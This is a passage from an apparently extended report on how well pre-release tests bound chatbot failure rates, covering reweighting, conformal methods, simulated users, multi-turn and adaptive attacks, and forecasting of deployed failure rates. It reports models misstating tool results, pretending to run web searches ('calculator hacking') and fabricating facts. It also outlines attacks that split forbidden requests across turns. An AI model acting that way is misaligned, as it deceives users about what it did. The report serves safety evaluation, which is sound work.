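where yᵢ is 1 if conversation i is a failure and 0 otherwise. A single failure among 520 conversations would normally give a rate of 0.19%. If that conversation is four times as likely in deployment as in the test, the reweighted estimate is 0.77%.

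This estimate averages exactly R(P) over repeated samples if two conditions hold. The test must be able to produce every conversation that P can produce, which statisticians call overlap. The chance of failure in a given conversation must also be the same in testing and in real use, which is no longer true if the developer updates the model or changes its system prompt after the test. A shift that changes how often each conversation occurs, but not the chance of failure within it, is called covariate shift.

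Reweighting can't improve the estimate when a test finds no failures, because the result is zero whatever the weights are. The test can still provide a bound through rejection sampling, in which the developer keeps each tested conversation with probability w(x)/B. The kept conversations are independent draws from P. With B = 10, about 52 of the 520 would remain, and 52 conversations without a failure give a bound of 5.6%, almost the same as multiplying 0.57% by ten.

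Researchers often summarise the loss of precision from reweighting as an effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². A chi-squared divergence of 3 cuts 520 conversations to about 130, which would suggest a bound of 2.3% on the failure rate. For rare failures, this bound can be far too low. With a divergence of 3, a region can have a probability of 13.7% under P but only 0.57% under Q, and a test of 520 conversations has a 5% chance of missing it. If the test misses the region and the ratio of P to Q is constant outside it, all the sampled weights are equal and the formula gives 520, although the model may fail in 13.7% of real conversations.

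#### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts limits on single predictions. It scores how wrong the prediction was in each of a set of past cases with known answers, then sets a limit that about 90% of those scores stay below. The score for a new case from the same distribution then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the limit. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to shifted data by weighting each past score by its density ratio.

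Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, which they split at random 5,000 times. When they shifted the test cases, the ordinary unweighted method's ranges contained the true value 82.2% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Using the true density ratios as weights raised this to 90.8%, though the results varied more from split to split. The data had only five input variables, and the researchers knew the ratios because they had created the shift themselves.

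The weighted method also gives the new conversation a weight and treats its score as infinite. Suppose the weights of 520 tested conversations add up to 520. A new conversation with a density ratio above 58 would then have more than 10% of the total weight, so no finite limit could achieve 90% coverage. The method would have to set an infinite limit, which satisfies the guarantee only because it excludes no scores.

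### Estimating the ratio for text

In practice, nobody knows the density ratio for real conversations. The usual approach is to train a classifier to tell tested conversations from deployed ones. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from deployment, and it learned from n_Q tested and n_P deployed conversations, the estimated ratio is

w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)) × n_Q / n_P.

With equal numbers of tested and real conversations, the ratio is 99 when c(x) = 0.99 and 199 when c(x) = 0.995. An error of half a percentage point in the classifier's output can double the estimated ratio, and the largest ratios affect the bound most. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that the method is sensitive to such errors and that the weights can vary widely when the distributions overlap little. Estimating P(x) and Q(x) separately is an alternative, but it works poorly for high-dimensional data.

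Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio from raw prompts because text has so many dimensions. They use embeddings instead, which typically consist of 384 to 1,024 numbers. Even then, a new prompt's ratio can be so much larger than those of the tested prompts that the limit excludes nothing. They therefore replace the new prompt's ratio with a weight that depends only on the tested prompts, by default the largest of those prompts' weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, this gave more reliable coverage than ordinary conformal prediction. However, a prompt unlike anything in the test gets the same limit as a familiar one.

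Embeddings can also miss the differences that cause failures. Suppose an embedding model gives nearly the same vector to a chemistry question with a jailbreak and to one without. Chemistry questions are equally common under P and Q, but 1% of them contain a jailbreak under Q and 20% under P. The estimated ratio for these questions is 1, so reweighting changes nothing, even though failures due to jailbreaks are 20 times as common in deployment.

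*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of conformal methods under shift to the difficulty of computing density ratios. It avoids estimating these ratios by capping the ratio between an AI system's new and old behaviour. A developer can do this for a model's replies, because the model provides their probabilities, but can't cap how often users send a given message. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), no algorithm can efficiently estimate an average under a shifted distribution in the general case without conditions on the densities or on the quantity being averaged.

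#### From ordinary chat to attacks

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) combines these steps into a procedure for language models. The procedure trains a classifier, puts an interval around each estimated ratio, applies rejection sampling, and then loosens the resulting bound to allow for errors in the ratios.

One experiment used toxicity scores between 0 and 1 for a model's replies to 40,000 chat queries. The aim was to bound the median score for replies to a different set of 38,961 queries, written by people trying to provoke harmful replies. The procedure used the text of these attack queries but no scores for the replies to them.

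A bound that ignored the shift was 0.00078, which was too low because the median in held-out attack data was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held, but it was about 19 times the measured median. Its confidence level is 90% rather than 95% because Zollo and colleagues allow a 5% chance of error for the ratios and another 5% for the bound. The interval around the ratios also depends on the assumption that both densities are smooth. A median is also a poor measure of rare failures, since nearly half of the replies could be highly toxic without changing it.

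The procedure needs a random sample of queries from P, which a developer may not have before release. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that one can't expect to sample from a true adversarial distribution, and they used the attack queries as a stand-in. They also don't see how to give a useful bound when P may differ from Q in any way and there are no data from P.

#### When the method declines to certify

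*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies question-answering systems that may pass difficult questions to a person. On shifted data, the system must still answer at least a certain share of questions and keep the share of wrong answers below a limit. The paper proves that if we know only a cap on the density ratio, then even with unlimited data, no procedure can match what is possible with known ratios across all such shifts.

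Their simulations covered 1,024 settings. With known ratios, the method certified the system in 583 settings, always correctly. With estimated ratios and a full allowance for estimation error, it certified the system in only eight, again always correctly. A simpler method that treated the estimates as exact clearly violated its guarantee in 662 settings. When they applied the cautious version to real questions, moving from the SQuAD dataset to NewsQA, it did not certify the system. Withholding certification is less useful than providing a bound, but it would have been the right result for the Welsh example.

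### Choosing the shifts in advance

Developers who can't estimate density ratios can instead decide which shifts to guard against. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) describes guarantees that hold for every reweighting of the inputs within a chosen class. One simple class covers all changes in the mix of conversation topics.

Suppose the developer divides conversations into ten topics and tests 52 from each, without a single failure. The 95% upper bound on risk is 5.6% for each topic. R(P) is a weighted average of the topics' risks, so it can't exceed the risk of the riskiest topic, and the 5.6% bound holds for any mix of topics. The developer doesn't have to correct for computing ten bounds, because the conclusion holds if the bound for the riskiest topic is correct. To lower the bound to 0.57% for every mix, the developer would need 520 conversations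 per topic without a failure, or 5,200 in all.

This requires conversations within each topic to have the same distribution under P and Q. If Welsh speakers ask about all ten topics, dividing conversations by topic doesn't protect them.

Developers can also respond to a shift after release. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied methods that predict an upper limit for each reply's risk score. The methods raise the limit when a score exceeds it and lower it slightly when a score stays below it. Over a long run, the share of scores above the limit approaches a chosen target, however the prompts change. Giving more weight to past prompts similar to the current one produced no consistent gain over simply using recent prompts.

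The guarantee depends on risk scores observed after release, so it can't support a decision about whether to release the model. It also covers the predictions rather than the model's behavior. If harmful replies become more common, the limit rises, and the developer still has to act on them, for example by sending high-risk replies to a person for review.

### How test prompts differ from real ones

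Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by embeddings. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, it was only about 0.056 on either measure. On two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both doesn't cover real use.

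These figures confirm that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. This is expected because the benchmarks are lists of harmful requests, and any collection on a narrow subject will be more similar to itself than to a broad one. We can't use these figures in the formulas above, because an average similarity of 0.056 doesn't determine the total variation distance or the largest density ratio.

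Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M contains ordinary use, while the benchmarks imitate attacks. The benchmarks could therefore differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether they do, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

If harmful requests make up a share a of deployment, then

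R(P) = a × (risk for harmful requests) + (1 − a) × (risk for all other conversations).

If a model has no failures on a benchmark of harmful requests, that result can bound the risk only for harmful requests, and only if the benchmark's requests are typical of real harmful requests. Conversations without harmful requests may well have a lower risk, but the benchmark provides no evidence of that.

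#### Shifts between groups of users

Real users also differ from one another. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English WildChat prompts from different months, user groups and places, in 192 combinations. Similarity, measured with MAUVE, averaged 0.96 between random samples of the same prompts, 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between time periods and 0.05 between places.

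They then trained 81 models, one for each combination of three base models and 27 sets of prompts and replies. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of another version of the same base model, trained on data that matched the test prompts, and picked the better answer each time.

| Type of shift | Average MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
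| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss of 73%, which is the share of comparisons lost, not a drop in performance. The comparisons measure the quality of answers rather than harm. They also show which training data worked better, but not how one released model's failure rate changes between groups.

The results are still a reason not to rely on a single measure of distance. By MAUVE, the user groups were slightly more alike than the time periods, but the models lost twice as many comparisons across user groups. Part of the difference may come from the design of the tests over time, in which the competing model was trained on the same earlier months plus later ones, so the two models had similar training data.

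#### Shifts between kinds of harm

In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied harm itself, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. In each trial, they chose the model with the fewest harmful replies on some of the requests, then compared its harm rate on the remaining requests with that of the model that was safest on those.

When the requests were divided at random, the chosen model's harm rate was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher, depending on how many models there were to choose from. When the remaining requests came from different categories, the gap was 4.5 to 11.3 points. With all 44 models available, the one that looked safest gave harmful replies to 11.3% of requests from the new categories on average, although each time at least one other model gave none.

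Some of this gap exists because a model picked as the safest after the results are known always looks good on those results. But the same is true of the random division, where the gap was much smaller. The model that is safest on the tested kinds of harm may therefore not be the safest on other kinds, so a developer who chooses it may not have the safest model for those.

### Can a developer know P in advance?

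Engineers who test other software have long tried to match their tests to actual use. In the early 1990s, John Musa of Bell Labs promoted the "operational profile", a list of the operations users carry out and the probability of each. For a telephone exchange, it might be 80% ordinary calls, 15% forwarded calls and 5% conference calls. Testers draw their test cases in these proportions, matching the test distribution Q to the distribution of actual use P, so that the failure rate they measure estimates the rate users will experience.

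Mukundan and colleagues doubt that this works for open-ended chat. They argue that defining a probability distribution over all possible inputs doesn't show that future interactions will follow it. Records of past conversations don't show this either, because what users write next may depend on the interface, the task and the model's replies. They conclude that an average benchmark score can't serve as a guarantee without a justified link between test data and future use.

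The disagreement is smaller than it looks. An exchange offers a fixed set of operations, and engineers can count how often customers use each one. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may justify a distribution in the same way. For more open-ended use, they recommend testing a range of plausible scenarios and making narrower claims that state which tasks, populations, languages and tools the evidence covers.

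Suppose, for example, that a pharmacy's chatbot only answers questions about opening hours and about combining medicines. The developer tests 520 conversations about opening hours and 52 about medicines and finds no failures. With 95% confidence that both bounds hold, the failure rate is at most 0.71% for opening hours and 6.8% for medicines. If the profile has a predicted share of 10% for conversations about medicines, the bound on R(P) is 1.3%. If the pharmacy's records later show that the share is 40%, the bound rises to 3.2%.

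The developer can make this correction without another test if people ask about medicines the same way the testers did. A profile of two tasks doesn't show whether they do. To check, the developer would have to compare the wording of real questions with that of the tested ones, which brings back the problem of estimating a density ratio for text.

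## What changes when users respond to the model or try to make it fail?

Chatbot users read each reply before they write the next message, so the model influences which conversations take place.

### The probability of a conversation, turn by turn

Let hᵢ be the history before user message i, meaning all earlier messages and replies. The probability of a conversation with n user messages is

P = U(u₁) × M(m₁ | u₁) × U(u₂ | h₂) × M(m₂ | h₂, u₂) × … × U(uₙ | hₙ) × M(mₙ | hₙ, uₙ).

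U is the probability that a user sends a given message after a given history, and M is the probability that the model gives a particular reply. Releasing a new model changes M. Even if U stays the same, users see different replies and so send different messages.

Suppose that 40% of users reword a request after a refusal, and that nobody rewords a request the model has answered. An old model refuses 10% of requests, so 4% of its conversations contain a reworded request. A new model refuses 50%, so 20% of its conversations do. If the new model fails in 5% of the conversations with a reworded request and in no others, it fails in 1% of all conversations. A developer who tested it on user messages recorded with the old model would estimate 0.2%, because only 4% of those conversations contain a reworded request.

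Small differences in user behaviour also multiply over a conversation. If each user message is 1.5 times as likely in deployment as in the test, the density ratio after ten messages is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Multiplying the 0.57% bound from 520 clean conversations by 58 gives 33%. If the model's ten replies also differ by this factor, because the tested conversations came from an older model, the ratio is about 3,300 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%.

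Few conversations reach the maximum ratio, but those few can matter. In a hypothetical ten-turn example, users send one of two kinds of message at each turn. The test uses both equally often, while real users choose the first kind 75% of the time. Only conversations with ten messages of the first kind reach the maximum ratio of 58. They make up 0.1% of test conversations and 5.6% of real ones. If the model fails in exactly those conversations, a test of 520 conversations has a 60% chance of finding no failures, although the real risk is 5.6%.

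### How risk adds up over a conversation

Let qₜ be the probability that a conversation has a harmful reply at turn t. The risk for a conversation of n turns is then

R ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ.

If each turn has a 0.1% risk of failure, the risk of at least one failure over 50 turns is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are independent. The risk is 4.9% if they are independent and 0.1% if the same 0.1% of conversations fail at every turn.

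Each qₜ has to be measured on the histories that users and the tested model actually produce by turn t. A developer who sends only opening messages measures q₁ and learns nothing about q₅₀. If the rate of harmful replies starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per turn, it reaches 5% at turn 50. If failures are independent across turns, 73% of 50-turn conversations would contain at least one harmful reply.

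*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to resist multi-turn attacks, proves that results on fixed single queries can't bound the risk of harmful replies in a conversation of several turns without further assumptions. Two models can score the same on those queries while one gives no harmful replies in a T-turn conversation and the other gives one on every turn.

Their paper also derives a bound that does hold under certain conditions:

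expected harmful replies ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L.

B is the probability that the original model would give to harmful continuations in the retrained model's conversations. ρ is the share of B that comes from contexts matching a training example with the same harmful intent. The bound assumes that training cut the harmful probability in those examples by a factor of at least e^Δ, and ε limits how much a context can differ from its matching example. L is any risk that training added elsewhere. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3 and ε = 0.5, the bound is 31% of B plus L. With ε = 1.5, the bound no longer shows any reduction.

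ε plays a similar role to the smoothness assumption, because it requires risk to carry over between conversations with the same intent. The formula doesn't replace multi-turn tests, because the developer still has to measure B, ρ and L in multi-turn conversations with the retrained model.

Adding up the replies that look harmful on their own can miss harm. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations that break a policy as a whole although every turn looks acceptable, for instance when a user splits a forbidden procedure into harmless-looking questions. A judge that reads one turn at a time would put every qₜ at zero. The judge has to read each reply together with its history to catch these failures.

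Even a judge that reads the whole conversation may do worse on real conversations than on constructed ones. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a small safety classifier, using a score where 1 means perfect separation of harmful and harmless conversations and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored about 1.0 on the paper's synthetic conversations, but 0.695 on a set with attacks written by people.

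### Bounds composed from single turns

Liu and colleagues provide multi-turn certificates that cover small edits to each message. They define p as the lowest probability that the next reply is safe, over all safe histories and all permitted edits. The probability that k replies in a row are safe is at least pᵏ. Because p is a minimum, the bound holds even if the attacker reads every reply before choosing the next edit.

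The bound weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer. With p = 0.95, it guarantees a 60% chance of staying safe for 10 turns and an 8% chance for 50. Liu and colleagues prove that pᵏ is the best possible bound for k turns without further assumptions, because some systems fail independently at every turn with probability 1 − p.

They therefore group conversation histories into clusters by embedding, and bound safety separately for turns that stay within a cluster and turns that move to another. In the paper's example of 20 turns, three turns move between clusters and are each safe with probability 70%, while the other 17 are each safe with probability 98%. Multiplying these probabilities gives 24%, compared with 12% from the simple bound with p = 0.9. But if an attacker could steer the conversation so that ten of the 20 turns moved between clusters, the product would be 2%.

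Another assumption, called safety persistence, uses the distance between a history's vector and the unsafe region. Let β be the lowest probability that the next reply is safe and this distance shrinks by no more than a fixed share. The bound is then βᵏ. The paper presents this as an improvement whenever β is larger than p, but these definitions rule that out because every outcome that counts towards β also counts towards p. The paper estimates β at 0.79 and p at 0.78 for LLaMA-2, so the small gain must come from estimation.

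Liu and colleagues tested six models with conversations that moved from harmless requests to a harmful one. The table compares the guaranteed share of conversations with only safe replies to the share observed in 100 trials.

| Model | Guaranteed, 5 turns | Observed, 5 turns | Guaranteed, 10 turns | Observed, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
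| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

No model did worse than its guarantee, but the attacks followed fixed templates and didn't adapt to the model's replies, which makes the attacker weaker, according to the paper. The persistence estimates also come from only about 100 sampled pairs of history and message per cluster. A confidence limit accounts for random variation in sampling, but an attacker would look for the worst pair, which may not be in the sample.

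Even a valid guarantee that the model will stay safe in 55% of five-turn conversations allows it to fail in the other 45%. To limit the risk to 1% over ten turns, the worst-case risk per reply must be about 0.1%. To show this by sampling, testers need about 3,000 replies without a failure for every combination of history and message that the attacker could choose.

### Simulated users

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to simulate the user. This replaces U with the simulator's probabilities, and a test with no failures bounds the risk in conversations between the simulator and the model being tested.

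Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, gave seven user simulators the tasks from about 1,000 real chatbot conversations. They labelled user messages by the kind of feedback each one gave. The total variation distance between simulated and real feedback was about 45% for simulators based on GPT-4o-mini and 6.7% for UserLM, a model trained on real user messages, including some from a collection that the study also used. Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real users did, and six of the seven simulators wrote at least twice as many words.

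Labels leave out most of what a message contains, so the distance between whole conversations is probably even larger. With a distance of 45%, the total variation bound on the real risk after 520 clean simulated conversations is about 46%. The real risk may be far lower, but the simulated test alone can't show that.

Simulated users also tend to make a model's job easier. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. A prompt based on these findings made one simulator more human in some respects,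 but its overall score for similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Tests with simulated users can overestimate or underestimate how often an agent succeeds with people, so a developer can't correct the results with a fixed adjustment. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people on 18 retail tasks in *Lost in Simulation*. On tasks where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. Chance may explain some of the second gap, because an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

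The gap also varied with the users' dialect, averaging 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a separate comparison on 115 tasks, using a different model to play the user changed the success rate by up to nine points.

These studies measured whether the agent completed a task, so they don't show whether simulated users make harmful replies more or less common. A medical study comes closer to measuring safety. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to assess written medical scenarios, and most participants had help from one of three language models. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. Simulated patients who consulted the models identified one in 60.7% of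 cases, and real participants who consulted them identified one in fewer than 34.5%.

The simulated patients' scores didn't even predict which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose. In one case, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The three models date from 2024, so the rates may differ for current models.

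*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable to simulators and concludes that they can be an effective, low-cost substitute for human tests of assistants. Both views could be right, since a simulator may rank assistants correctly while misjudging how often each one fails. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that it isn't clear what realistic conversations with mental-health chatbots should look like. Therapy transcripts are a poor model because people are usually more direct with chatbots.

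Zhou and colleagues recommend running broad comparisons with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. That check is not enough to bound the risk for human users. If a developer has 520 simulated conversations and 52 human ones, all without failures, the human ones alone give an upper bound on the risk of 5.6%. The simulated ones can lower that bound only if the developer assumes something about how the two kinds of conversation are related.

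### Users who search for a failure

The average failure rate over Q doesn't limit how often someone can make the model fail if they choose the conversation. For example, an attacker may know the one conversation in a million that always fails. The general bounds for shifted distributions don't help either, because the attacker's density ratio relative to Q can be a million or more for that conversation.

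R(Q) also doesn't measure how long it takes to find that conversation, because attackers can learn from each reply instead of guessing at random. If each reply showed which half of the remaining candidates contained the failure, an attacker could find one failure among a million candidates in 20 queries. Real replies reveal much less, but attackers use them to adjust their next messages, often moving in small steps from harmless questions towards the harmful goal.

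When attackers learn from the model's replies, what counts as a trial also changes. Kaur treats a whole attack campaign as one trial because each message depends on the results of earlier ones. Suppose testers run 20 independent campaigns of 500 messages each, and all of them fail. Treating the 10,000 messages as independent trials would give a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the chance that a message succeeds. The correct calculation uses 20 trials and gives a bound of 13.9% on the chance that a campaign succeeds. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 failed campaigns with no successes, and 1% takes 299.

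Even these bounds apply only to attackers with skills, tools and time similar to the testers'. If ten testers ran two campaigns each, a cautious developer would count ten trials rather than twenty, and the bound would rise to 26%. If the testers shared what they learned, the whole exercise might count as one trial, with a bound of 95%.

A low success rate per campaign may also offer little protection once many people attack the model. If each campaign has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent campaigns have a 63% chance of at least one success.

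### An average bound or a bound for each context

A developer can still bound an attacker's average success rate by writing the attacker's strategy as a program, as Wang and colleagues did for C3LLM's adaptive distribution. The developer runs the program many times independently and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate. The developer can use this method to compare two models, or one model with and without a new safeguard.

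Simulated users can be useful for stress-testing a chatbot without being realistic. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated profiles, which combine five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six kinds of intent. The researchers designed the profiles as stress tests and didn't try to reproduce the full variety of real patients. The results can show which chatbot handles those profiles best, but the ranking may change with a different or more skilled attacker.

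The alternative is to bound the risk separately in each context, so that it doesn't matter how users choose their messages. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that nobody can test every combination of query and output. They propose computing a bound while the system runs and blocking any action whose bound is too high. For a chatbot, the context would be the conversation so far and the action would be the next reply.

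The method uses a set of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability of harm for any context and action. Each theory has a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrive. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the method uses the highest probability of harm from any theory that is still plausible.

A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

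true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories,

at all times and in every context. The result doesn't require independent data, and it covers contexts that an attacker chooses.

Suppose three theories start with equal prior weights. After some data, their weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, and their harm probabilities for a proposed reply are 0.1%, 2% and 40%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. All three theories then remain plausible and the bound is 40%, although the weighted average is only 4.7%. Raising α to 0.2 would exclude the third theory and lower the bound to 2%, but that bound would be too low if the third theory were true.

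Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The safeguard blocked almost every action when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it rarely blocked any, and explosions were frequent.

The proposal is far from a working safeguard for chatbots. The guarantee holds only if the true theory is in the set and has a prior weight above zero. Adding theories makes the set more likely to include the true one, but it reduces the weight each theory can have, so α must be smaller and the bound more cautious. The paper lists unsolved problems, including how to compute the weights efficiently and how to allow for errors that an agent might exploit in a learned estimate of the bound.

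Risk accumulates over repeated actions even when the bound for each context is correct. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action in their game had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 25 actions would have about a 93% chance of causing at least one.

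## Do estimates made before release match failure rates after release?

Testers can't check every assumption behind a risk estimate before release, but they can test the assumptions together afterwards by comparing the estimate with the failure rate in real use. Williams and colleagues did this for successive ChatGPT models, using a method they call deployment simulation.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

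The simulation starts from conversations that users had with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues picked user messages from these conversations at random and kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message. The new model then wrote the next reply. For example, a user might ask GPT-5.2 for a recipe, object to the answer and then ask for a source. If the simulation used the third message, it would keep all three messages and GPT-5.2's two replies, and GPT-5.4 would write the third reply.

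The test distribution Q consists of the openings of real conversations, each followed by one new reply. This removes the need for simulated users, but the openings still reflect how users responded to the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

The sample contained about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they reply. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business traffic, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations and the coding agent Codex. They applied these exclusions to both the forecasts and the measured rates, so we can't infer from a close match between the two whether the forecasts are accurate for people who upload their medical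 records, for example.

A grader model checked replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate, extremism and unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the others concern misleading the user, such as by inventing the results of a web search. The grader labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so the rates are failures per 100,000 replies rather than per conversation.

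The same grader labelled the simulated and the real replies, so the study tests whether the simulation predicts what the grader will flag. It does not measure how many of those flags are correct. A constant rate of false alarms can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. For example, if the grader wrongly flags 10 replies in every 100,000 and true failures rise from 2 to 4, the flagged rate rises only from 12 to 14. A forecast of 12 would then look accurate even though true failures had doubled.

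### Predicting whether failures become more common

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where a failure's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a fixed test of prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases, and the real rate changed by at least that factor in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the fixed test did so in seven (54%).

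News coverage tends to omit that the 92% figure applies only to large changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, for example, gives it as the share of error trends predicted correctly. Over all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the trend correctly in 20 (74%) and the fixed test in 16 (59%).

The comparison also depends on how ties count. Three of the fixed test's six misses concern extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation is correct in nine of the remaining ten and the fixed test in seven.

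But the ties also show a weakness of fixed tests. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of extremist content in real use rose about fivefold, although neither model had any failures on the test. For non-violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe replies to the test prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.3 to 11.4 per 100,000.

### Predicting how common they will be

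The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. The table gives eight of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
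| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall, but the rate more than tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far one can rely on the method in its current form. For disallowed content, the forecast was too low in eight of the 11 categories.

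Over 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that repeats the previous model's rates will also correlate strongly with the outcome, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous model's rates.

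Forecasts exist only for kinds of failure that somebody has already listed. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit to find new ones. They found in retrospect that auditing the simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common.

They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds of failure. To estimate how common a missed kind could be, they assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 conversations would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is therefore at most 5%. Under these assumptions, no new kind of failure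 was more common than about three in 100,000 conversations, with 95% confidence. Detecting rarer failures requires other methods.

### The last model's rate as a rival forecast

Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a failure rate of p, and K of N real replies turn out to be failures, the score is

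−[ K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 but a slightly worse average. The test of the hypothesis gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no support at all.

The simulation gave better estimates than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. We should expect this difference, since assuming no change is more accurate when rates change little. But the developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so can't use the simulation only for those categories.

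The average also depends mostly on common failures. For extremism, the simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate, which improved its score by 0.000014. For fabricated facts, its forecast was further off, which worsened its score by 0.000996, about 70 times as much. The score therefore shows very little about rare failures, which may be the most harmful.

The result changed twice. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts. The table gives the p-values at each stage.

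| Forecasts | Against the last model's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
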